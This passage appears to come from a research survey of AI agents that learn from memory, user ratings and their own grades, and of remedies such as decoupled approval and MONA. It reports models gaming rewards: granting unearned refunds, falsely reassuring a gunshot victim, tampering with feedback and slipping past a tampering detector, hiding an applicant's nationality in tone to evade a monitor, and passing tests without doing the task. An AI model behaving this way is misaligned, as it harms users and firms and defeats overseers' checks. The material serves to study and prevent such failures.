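| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

Shao and colleagues report that leading models, including GPT-5, made harmful choices in more than 60% of cases. The average for the seven models in this run, 68%, fits that claim, but GPT-5's own rate is 35%. Still, even GPT-5 made a harmful choice in eight of the ten service cases.

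Without any memory, none of the models made a harmful choice. The instructions set the same target of 90 points in both conditions, so the target alone didn't cause the behaviour. The zero may slightly understate the rate of harmful choices, because the judge was asked whether memory had led the agent to an inappropriate decision. If the researchers asked the same question about agents with no memory, the answer would nearly always be no. Still, a model seems unlikely to refund an order in reply to a question about exchanges unless something in its context favoured refunds.

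The hand-written histories were also more one-sided than a real shop's records, which would rarely show a 99.5% success rate for one action and 2% for another. The results therefore show how models respond when their memory strongly favours a bad action, but not how often a working agent would build up such a memory.

### What ten remembered cases leave out

In this invented example, the agent of an electronics shop remembers ten rated conversations.

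| Customer's situation | What the agent did | Cases | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product arrived faulty | Gave a refund | 5 | 96 |
| Asked how returns work | Gave a refund | 1 | 99 |
| Wanted a refund after the deadline | Explained the policy | 4 | 20 |

A new customer asks how exchanges work. Refunds have an average rating of 96.5, and explanations have an average of 20. The most similar past case is the refund that scored 99, so the agent offers a refund.

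The comparison is unfair because the agent mostly gave refunds to people who were entitled to them, and the only explanations it remembers went to people who were bound to be disappointed. The comparison also leaves out customers who didn't give a rating. Suppose another 40 people asked a question, got a correct answer and left without rating it. If each would have given a 90, the true average for explanations is about 84.

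The shop could have a model estimate the missing ratings from the conversations, but the model can overestimate how satisfied a polite customer is. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), a study of 70,000 support conversations, gives examples in which a model predicted satisfaction of 4 out of 5 but the customer gave a 1. One of these customers had written in a neutral tone about a donation that went out twice.

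Even with a complete set of ratings, the refund would score higher. Customers with a question rate a refund 99 and a good answer 90, because people like getting money back. The ratings don't include what the refund costs the shop. If a refund costs $60 and the shop values each rating point at 10 cents, the refund is worth $9.90 − $60 = −$50.10 to the shop, while the answer is worth $9.

Subtracting the cost of every refund would create the opposite problem. For a customer with a faulty product, a refund would be worth −$50.40 and a refusal rated 20 would be worth $2, so the agent would learn to turn away customers the shop owes money. The shop should subtract the cost only if the customer had no right to the refund, so it has to check the order and the policy first.

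Customers are unlikely to report this hack, because the agent earns their good ratings by benefiting them at the firm's expense. Cursor expects its users to expose hacks by objecting to them, but few people complain about an unexpected refund. The loss appears in the firm's accounts, which the agent doesn't see.

In medicine, an agent that learns from ratings can harm the people who give them. One of the histories in Shao and colleagues' test included angry ratings from people the agent had sent to hospital for what turned out to be a panic attack or trapped gas. Reassuring people had earned good ratings. When a user then reported a gunshot wound to the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested rest, water and steady breathing. Shao and colleagues point out that patients who are seriously harmed after false reassurance often can't leave a rating, so the worst outcomes would be missing from such a memory.

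Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with the same wound to call an ambulance, and reasoned that the low ratings came from cases that weren't emergencies. Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes trigger a model's safety training, which would help explain the low counts in finance. But this protection is unreliable, since Claude still made a harmful choice in six of the ten medical cases.

### A sudden change at round 60

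The researchers also let an agent build its own memory over 100 rounds of simulated customer service. Qwen2.5-72B played both the agent and the customers, who described a problem or asked about a policy. The agent picked an action and replied, then stored an evaluator's score and comments in its memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers tried the agent on ten test requests.

The agent's behaviour held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund request sometime after round 50 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings.

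In training, a single rating usually has little effect, because each update combines many examples and changes the weights only slightly. An agent with a memory, however, can copy a single well-rated case in its next reply. Testing every ten rounds caught the change quickly here, but a busy agent could serve thousands of customers between tests.

Each copied refund can also add another highly rated refund to the memory. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, work out how a wrong score gains influence in this way. They studied agents whose work a language model scores, but the reasoning also fits customers' ratings. They measure the influence of a remembered case as

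influence = chance of retrieving it × trust in it once retrieved.

Some agents retrieve high-scoring cases more often. Asadolahi and colleagues model the chance of retrieval as proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the stored score, from 0 to 1, and a smaller T means a stronger preference for high scores. If T is 0.5 and a bad case has a score of 0.8 when it deserves 0, its chance of retrieval can grow by a factor of up to e^(0.8/0.5), or about five. Other agents choose cases only by their similarity to the new request. A high score doesn't make these agents retrieve a bad case more often, but they still see the score and rely on the case more because of it.

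The simulation is weaker evidence than the 40 cases. It has only ten test requests, so one changed answer moves the harmful rate by ten percentage points. It is also unclear what earned a high rating, because the evaluator's instructions printed in the paper are for a different task, in which a shopper gives high scores only to a seller who lies about a drone.

### Correcting what the agent remembers

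Shao and colleagues told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently. Across the models, this reduced harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. The instruction is easy to add, but it leaves the misleading cases in memory and relies on the model to discount them.

The shop could instead correct the scores. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that rescaling them all by the same rule won't work, because two cases with the same score get the same new score even if one was right and the other wrong. If a deserved refund and an undeserved one both have a 98, the shop needs other information to tell them apart.

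A second opinion from a stronger model may not supply that information. In a memory of factual answers, the stored scores correlated at only 0.22 with whether the answers were correct. Correcting the scores with GPT-5.4's verdicts raised the correlation to 0.32, while using a checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. For the shop, the outside evidence would be the order record and the refund policy. A medical adviser has no such record until someone finds out what happened to the patient.

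Correcting an agent's memory can be better than switching it off. On a test of database queries, an agent that used its own unchecked scores answered 54.0% correctly, compared with 52.4% for one without a memory. Lowering the scores of suspect memories raised the first agent's accuracy to 56.9%.

### Reading the memory

Because the memory is text, the shop could search it for refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them, and would find the case with the 99. If the agent had learned the same habit through training, the shop might notice that refunds were rising but would struggle to trace the rise to particular ratings.

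Someone who reads the entries one by one can still miss what the agent has learned from them. In the example, the pattern that refunds get high ratings isn't written in any of the ten cases. The agent infers it from the whole set each time it answers.

Memory entries can make an agent less safe even when they all look harmless. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent save strategies from ordinary software tasks. Its success rate on 50 such tasks rose from 46% to 60%, but the share of malicious-code requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

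*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar decline in seven models that remembered only harmless tasks. GPT-4o, acting as a web-browsing agent, complied with 37% of one set of harmful requests before it had a memory and 51% afterwards. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, it complied with 38%, so the longer prompt wasn't the cause. They attribute most of the decline to the kind of experience the agents stored, which showed them how to complete tasks but not when to refuse.

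The shop therefore has to test the agent with its memory attached, as well as read the entries. The same applies to skills, which are reusable written procedures. *SkillMaster* (2026) says that OpenClaw and the coding agent Claude Code already rely on them. *SkillBoost* (2026) warns that edits to a skill often help with the cases that prompted them but damage previously stable behaviour. A test covering only recent cases would miss that damage.

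### Undoing what the agent has learned

The shop can delete a misleading case, and the agent's next reply will no longer draw on it. If a model has instead learned a bad habit through changes to its weights, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint but loses everything useful the model has learned since.

Many memory systems keep adding entries and have no way to return to an earlier state. *ChronoMem* (2026) adds snapshots and a version history to agents built with ADK, Google's open-source framework. An operator can restore an earlier memory state by giving its version number or describing it.

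But deleting one entry may not be enough. Suppose nobody notices the unrequested refund until the agent has given 20 more like it. Each has its own high rating, and the success rate for refunds includes all 21. If the shop deletes only the first case, the agent still has 20 others to copy. Restoring a snapshot from before the first refund would remove them all, but also any good answers the agent had learned since. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found no work that formally traces a deletion through dependent entries, summaries and later actions.

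It would be better to catch the first bad case before the agent can copy it. Shao and colleagues recommend logging every change an agent makes to itself, keeping known safe versions and running safety tests before a change goes live, though they didn't try these measures. The shop's tests would have to include ordinary questions about exchanges, where the right reply has the low rating in memory.

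## Models that grade themselves

An agent that grades its own work has a reward for every task as soon as it finishes. It doesn't need an answer key, and it doesn't have to wait for ratings from customers, many of whom never give one. Self-grading appeals most for hard problems. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) points out that even people may not know the right answers to such problems. But the same model produces both the work and the grade, so a mistake in one can easily carry over to the other.

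Most experiments on self-grading use maths problems. Researchers can hide the answers during training and use them afterwards to check what the model really learned.

### Agreement, confidence and written verdicts

One way to grade without an answer key is to have the model answer the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. The reward for an answer y is

R(y) = 1 if y is the most common answer, and 0 otherwise.

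In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the questions it has to answer. They sampled 64 answers to each question to find the most common one, then trained on 32 of the 64. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

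Another method rewards confidence. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability p. The entropy of these probabilities,

H = −Σ p ln p,

is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. If two tokens are equally likely, H is 0.69, and if one of them has a 99% probability, H is 0.06. The reward is the average of −H over the response, so the model earns more by being surer of each word.

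The third method is a written verdict, in which the model is prompted to judge whether its own answer is right, and the reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no. This also works for tasks such as writing a report, where a vote is impossible because no two attempts are identical. The judge in OpenClaw-RL is similar, but it also reads what happened next.

### One question with a popular wrong answer

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 35% of its attempts, the same wrong answer in 40%, and other wrong answers in the remaining 25%. The most common answer wins the vote and gets a reward of 1, while all other answers get 0. With the average reward of 0.4 as the baseline, the winning wrong answer has an advantage of +0.6 and the right answer has an advantage of −0.4.

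If p is the share of attempts that give the majority answer, and a round of training multiplies the odds of that answer by k, its new share is

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

With k = 2, the question develops like this:

| Rounds of training | Popular wrong answer | Right answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 0.73 |
| 5 | 96% | 3% | 0.96 |
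| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.00 |

The developer sees only the last column, which would look the same if the popular answer were right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the majority answer's share approaches 100% in this way if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update increases its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

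Taking more samples doesn't help. With 64 attempts, the wrong answer in this example wins about two-thirds of the votes, and with 1,000 it wins over 95% of them. A small sample leaves some chance that the right answer wins early and becomes the majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case of two possible answers and finds that more samples make the vote steadier but can't correct a wrong majority. The paper adds that a developer generally can't detect a wrong majority without outside information, because a decisive one looks just as reliable as a right one.

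Zuo and colleagues found that their method worked on the AIME problems even though only 37% of the early votes picked the right answer. Their explanation is that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. When a model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the winning answer and correctly get a reward of 0.

The share of rewards that are correct is a generous measure of reward quality. Suppose 17% of the attempts give the same wrong answer, 5% give the right answer, and the other 78% give scattered wrong answers. If the most common answer earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, then 78% of the rewards are correct, yet every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer. So the scatter of wrong answers can't fully explain the gains.

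### Why training on wrong votes can still help

A better explanation is that the model trains on many questions at once. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that, at practical batch sizes, a question's own vote accounts for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers that question. The rest comes from the other questions in the batch, because they all change the same weights.

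Correct votes tend to push the weights in a common direction, towards whatever skills the questions share, while wrong votes largely cancel out because they push in unrelated directions. On five models, the average update from majority votes pointed the same way as the average update from true answers, within the margin of error. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority, but the batch's update still improved the expected score on 82% of them. The popular wrong answer in the table could become less likely if the other questions in its batch taught the model something useful.

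The errors cancel out only if they differ. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the true grades at random, the direction of the update didn't change. When they flipped the same share by a fixed rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the update no longer pointed the right way. They expect self-grading to fail where many questions share an error, such as a common misconception, or where the model returns to the same questions so often that its errors build up.

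The comparison also leaves out questions where the sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because rewards based on the true answers then give no direction to compare with. This excluded 92 of 256 questions for the main model. When every sampled answer is wrong, a vote can still reward one of them. Training on true answers still produced the better model in the end.

### Early gains and later collapse

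In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, rewarding it in one run for matching the true answers and in another for matching the majority vote among its own answers. Early on, the model trained on majority votes matched or beat the other on three sets of competition problems. With more training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

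The same study compares five rewards. In the table, p is the probability of the token the model wrote, and H is the entropy at that point.

| Reward | Formula | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 for the most common answer, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Average distance from a state in which all tokens are equally likely | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Average of −H | Repeated text |
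| Trajectory-level entropy | Average of ln p | Repeated text |
| Probability | All the values of p multiplied together | Very short responses |

The distance in the second row is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

The last three failures follow from the formulas. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the probability reward is 0.35 for a response of 10 tokens and 0.00003 for one of 100 tokens, so the model learns to say very little. Averaging removes this penalty on length, but a model that repeats a phrase gets a high reward because it can predict each next word almost perfectly.

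The researchers varied the batch size, the number of answers per question, the randomness of the answers and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Performance eventually got worse under nearly all settings, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

How soon a model fails also depends on what it could do before training. In another comparison, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's rewards that were correct kept falling, and its training failed by step 40, while Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted until about step 200. A Qwen model of the same size that had already learned from worked examples of reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found one exception, a maths-specialised model that stayed stable with majority voting on maths problems but collapsed after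 about 200 steps when the reward was self-certainty.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes, and its accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps. The model then collapsed, learning to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) gives an example of a model that reasons correctly and then answers "0". Always answering "0" earns the maximum reward because the model's answers always agree with each other.

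Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when accuracy peaks, which a developer can detect with a small set of problems whose answers are known. This works, but it requires known answers, which self-grading was supposed to make unnecessary. A developer without them can still watch for sudden jumps in the reward and in the model's distance from its original version. In the researchers' runs, both jumped just as accuracy began to fall.

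### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

He and colleagues found that more training data made a self-grading model less reliable, the opposite of its usual effect. They trained the same model on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model hacked the reward with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, every run on 512 collapsed and none on 32 did.

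The threshold therefore lies between 128 and 512, but only for this model, this kind of problem and this length of training. A "stable" run can also still make the model confidently wrong on the problems it trains on. One run used 32 problems chosen because the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, every vote was wrong and the model was increasingly sure of its answers, yet its scores on two other sets of problems improved, so training had not damaged its general ability.

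He et al. suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local changes to its weights, while a large set of problems forces a broader change. Ding (2026) gives a more precise explanation in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, based on the weights that problems share. Analysing a single question can't explain why a model would give every question the same answer, because the model should settle on a separate answer for each one.

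Ding starts with N problems that each have two possible answers, A and B. Let zᵢ be positive when the model prefers A on problem i and negative when it prefers B. Majority voting pushes zᵢ towards whichever answer the model already prefers, with a strength F(zᵢ). Part of what the model learns applies only to that problem, and part applies to all of them:

change in zᵢ = (η/N) × F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems).

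Here η is the size of each training step and λ measures how strongly shared weights couple the problems. If half the problems favour A and half favour B, the average of F is zero and each problem settles separately. But chance will create a slight imbalance, say towards A. The shared term then nudges every problem towards A, which increases the imbalance.

This feedback works only while the problems are undecided. With three sampled answers per problem, it stops once the preferred answer has a probability above about 79%. So there is a race between each problem making up its mind and the shared tilt growing large enough to drag them all to one answer. Adding problems slows the first process, because each gets only 1/N of the training, but not the second. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

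N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the initial tilt and G is larger when the model starts out less certain.

In Ding's simulations, the critical number was about 536 when the preferred answer started at 62%. This happens to be close to the language model's threshold, but the match isn't confirmation, because Ding chose the coupling strength, and halving it would have raised the critical number more than fourfold.

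Ding also trained a small neural network to tell whether three digits add up to more than another three. Redesigning the network to remove the shared tilt prevented collapse entirely, and putting the tilt back restored it, which is good evidence for the mechanism. But predictions of collapse based on the untrained network were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding hasn't tested the theory on a pretrained language model.

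One proposed remedy was to reward the network for giving both answers equally often. The network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned a rule that split its answers evenly and had nothing to do with the task. A developer who only watched for identical answers would have missed the drop in accuracy.

### An agent with a small stream of similar work

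These results might seem to favour an agent that learns on the job in one small firm. Suppose the invoice agent considers each invoice several times before acting and learns from its most common decision. At 100 invoices a week, it seems to be on the safe side of the threshold.

But in the stable runs, the model saw each of the 32 problems about 600 times, whereas the invoice agent sees each invoice only once and handles 5,200 of them in a year. None of these experiments tested learning from a steady stream of new tasks, which Zuo and colleagues list as future work.

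It is also unclear whether similar tasks make collapse more or less likely. In Ding's formula, doubling the coupling strength λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. But Ding also describes a protective kind of coupling, in which growing more confident about one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to the others. If this coupling is strong enough, adding data no longer causes collapse. Invoices could be coupled in both ways, and the balance would have to be measured.

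Shared mistakes are the clearer danger. If the agent wrongly believes that it can pay small invoices without a delivery record, it will make that mistake on every such invoice, and the wrong votes will push the weights in the same direction instead of cancelling out. The agent may still write sensible messages and pass general tests, but it will become more certain that it should pay these invoices.

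### Safety after self-training

Even when a model grades itself accurately, it can lose abilities that the grade doesn't cover. Shao and colleagues, whose memory experiments appear in the previous section, also tested models that had changed their own weights. Some came from Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks, tries to solve them and learns from whether the code runs correctly. Every model trained this way scored lower than before on safety tests, such as tests of how it responds to harmful requests.

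To see when this happened, Shao and colleagues repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, with no sudden drop that might have alerted a developer.

The change was easier to see in SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and sets itself harder tasks based on its recent failures. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

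The result for Absolute-Zero probably arose because the reward covered only whether the code worked, so nothing in training preserved the habit of refusing. Faulty grades can't explain it, because the computer checked the code by running it. Shao and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier version, so the results don't show whether self-made tasks do more damage than the same amount of training on tasks written by people. Either way, developers who let an agent train itself need to keep testing its safety separately.

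### When checking is easier than producing

A model that gives written verdicts may also favour its own style. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognise their own text. The better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own text over writing that people considered equally good.

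If this bias adds one point to the score of everything the model writes, it doesn't affect training, because the baseline also rises by one point and the advantages stay the same. The bias does harm when the model compares its work with someone else's, for example when it decides whether a clerk's correction is an improvement. It can also do harm if the model gives its most typical phrasing the highest scores, because training will then make its writing more uniform.

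The main argument for self-grading is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 64 from 2, 3, 7 and 10 may take several attempts, but anyone can check that (7 × 10) − (2 × 3) = 64.

He and colleagues trained two small models on this puzzle, using each model's written verdicts on its own solutions as the reward. Both learned much more than they did when rewarded for confidence. Around step 200 they started to exploit their own checking, and their verdicts became less accurate. The verdicts then recovered, and the number of correct solutions kept rising. A model already trained to follow instructions improved from just above 60% to over 80%, and succeeded with both checking prompts tested. Without that earlier training, the model succeeded with only one of them.

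The gap in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it is widest when a program can do the checking. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but the proof checker Lean can verify it in seconds if it is written in Lean's formal language. Code can be run against tests. These checks don't loosen as the model learns, but they cover only what someone has specified. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and ImpossibleBench showed how coding agents can pass tests without doing the task. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines this kind of checking with majority voting and illustrates how a tool can overturn a wrong answer that the vote would have reinforced.

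Checking is no easier than doing the work when both take the same knowledge. Suppose the invoice agent gets 20 of 100 invoices wrong, and an independent check would catch 80% of the mistakes, letting four through. If 15 of the 20 mistakes come from misunderstanding the firm's rule on delivery records, the agent will misunderstand the rule the same way when it checks its own work. It will approve all 15, along with one of the other five.

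Training on these verdicts would remove the careless mistakes but keep the misunderstanding. The agent could end up approving all 100 of its decisions even though 15 were still wrong. Checking more often or more carefully wouldn't change this. The agent would need access to the written rule, or to a clerk who knows what the rule means.

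## What can take the place of a designer's review

A designer can review a simulated task and fix its scoring before any agent learns from it. With an agent that learns on the job, the developer has to limit the ways the agent can game its reward and catch the hacks that still occur. Some safeguards change how the agent trains, and others change how the developer tests and releases new versions.

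Which safeguard works depends on what the agent exploits. Wang and colleagues distinguish four targets in their survey of reward hacking. A model can exaggerate surface features associated with high scores, as Meta's chatbot did with its farewells. It can produce an acceptable result without doing the work, as with the patch that returned answers from a prepared table. It can use a blind spot in the scorer, such as a judge that accepts empty answers. It can also change the environment the score depends on, for example by editing a test file.

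### When an agent can choose what it learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns what its reward is while already pursuing it. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right goal, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if medicine is. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child gets the most reward by asking the mother, and so picks a goal without learning anything.

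The invoice agent could do the same if one clerk wanted every invoice cleared by evening and another wanted every mismatch reported. If the agent takes its goal from whichever clerk it asks, and clearing invoices earns more reward, it has an incentive to ask the first clerk.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that rule this out. Let h be the history of everything the agent has done and seen, and P(R | h) the probability that the learning process then assigns to the reward function R. The average reward function after that history is

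e(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R, summed over all R.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the average of e(h) over all the histories that could follow is the same for every policy π:

Σ P(h | π) × e(h) does not depend on π.

So the agent can't push the learning, on average, towards a reward that is easier to earn. This has to hold at every point in the history, including the start.

The stronger property is that the right reward is a fact about the world, which the agent can only discover. Let μ stand for one of the ways the world might be. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there are fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for which

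P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all μ.

The agent's actions can change how much it knows about μ, but not which reward goes with μ.

| What the child believes about the parents | Learning process | What the child can do |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but on which career is unknown | Uninfluenceable | Find out by asking either one |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Choose whose answer counts |
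| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Choose the career |

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if the other side wins instead. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent only has to lose, which is much easier than winning.

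Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the child as an agent on a small grid, and treated the mother's answer as correct. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them. Until it asked, it treated each career as half right, so it valued the banker's money at 5. After asking, it could get a reward of only 1. It therefore went straight to the money, expecting a reward of 4.9 after the penalty for moving, but its true reward was −0.1. An invoice agent might similarly avoid asking whether small payments need a delivery record.

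The proposed remedy is to learn from what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In the simulation, the default was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted no matter what the agent did. With this change, the agent fetched the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9. In a real workplace, the equivalent is the rating a customer would have given without the agent's influence, which nobody can observe.

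Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. A firm that wants to correct its agent as it works will therefore have to accept some risk that the agent steers the corrections.

### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tried to remove one way an agent can steer its feedback, which is by taking actions that change the score it receives. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, and asks a supervisor about the other, k. Training then makes k more or less likely according to the supervisor's approval, and ignores the outcome of a.

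Suppose a clerk would give 8 points to an honest report and 2 to altering the score display, and altering the display adds 10 points to the next score shown. An ordinary agent gets 8 points for the honest report and 12 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent alters the display half the time, questions about the honest report bring an average of 13 points, and questions about altering the display bring 7. Tampering adds 5 points to both averages, so the honest report still scores 6 points higher.

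In general, the agent sees

score = approval of k + distortion caused by a.

The agent picks a and k independently, so the distortion has the same average for every k and drops out of the expected update.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10 points.

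| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from asking for approval of single actions instead of adding up reward over the whole episode. An agent trained that way tampered when it happened to pass the blocks but didn't seek them out. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent with secure rewards, but also reduced the true reward by about 7%. An agent trained with a second version of the method, based on a different learning algorithm, did worse, tampering in 12% of episodes and earning a true reward of 11.9.

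The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that did train against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The judge that filtered conversations in the experiment with simulated users had a similar weakness.

Decoupled approval protects against tampering that shifts all scores equally. It doesn't help if the agent's action changes the supervisor's opinion of one particular answer, as when a false report leads a clerk to approve the next wrong payment. It doesn't stop sycophancy either, because a user who prefers flattery will approve of it even when the agent only proposes it. The supervisor also has to know enough to judge an action's long-term effects. In the game, the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards.

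The method also can't use most of the signals that companies collect from live products, because those signals exist only for actions the agent took. For example, a user can keep an edit only if the agent made it, or buy after a pitch only if the agent sent it. Feedback on an action the agent never took has to come from asking someone.

### Training one step at a time

Some hacks need several steps, none of which looks wrong by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for these cases. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

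reward now + expected rewards from all later steps.

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

reward now + approval of this step.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing its results. The agent can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only through steps whose value the overseer can see in advance.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward first for tests that were valid and correct, and then for code that passed. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both earn 0.9, while the code that follows earns 1.0 on the easy ones and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training favours easy tests because their total reward is 1.9, compared with 1.5 for thorough tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the 0.9 earned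 by the tests themselves, so it doesn't favour either kind.

In ten repetitions of each method, the model with ordinary training learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, including some that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model, which received exactly the same feedback, had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

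In the second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the debt of a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as very low compared with income, but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little money left over. The monitor did not penalise this. Swapping the nationalities made the model's decisions much less accurate, which showed that it was relying on nationality. The MONA model's accuracy didn't change, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

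MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Chatbots trained on ratings of single replies already learn in much the same short-sighted way, and ChatGPT still became sycophantic. The agent also still has an incentive to make each step look good to the overseer, so Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

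An agent trained with MONA also misses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues think the loss is too great for current systems, and recommend better monitoring first. They would make an exception where a developer can't tolerate even rare, disguised failures. Paying suppliers might be such a case, since few firms need unexpected strategies for it.

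With MONA, how often the agent does the task as intended depends heavily on the quality of the overseer. In a third experiment, an agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the published data that an agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the agent never did this and completed the task as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a small model trained on examples. With the best version of that model, the agent still never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

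That may be due more to the short training than to learned overseers. Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of the results come from single runs. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. There seems to be no published test from 2026 of MONA or decoupled approval on language-model agents, so the value of either method for a live product remains uncertain.

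### Limits on how far training can move the model

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the model drifts away from its starting point. This makes extreme behaviour expensive without anyone having to say which behaviour is bad. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared such a penalty with a method of their own on several small models. To measure sycophancy, they tested whether a model kept a correct answer when the user disagreed. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

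| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| Reward model and drift penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| Reward model and auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 |

The penalty slows down both good and bad changes. It removed about 41% of the sycophancy that training had added and 26% of the gain in helpfulness.

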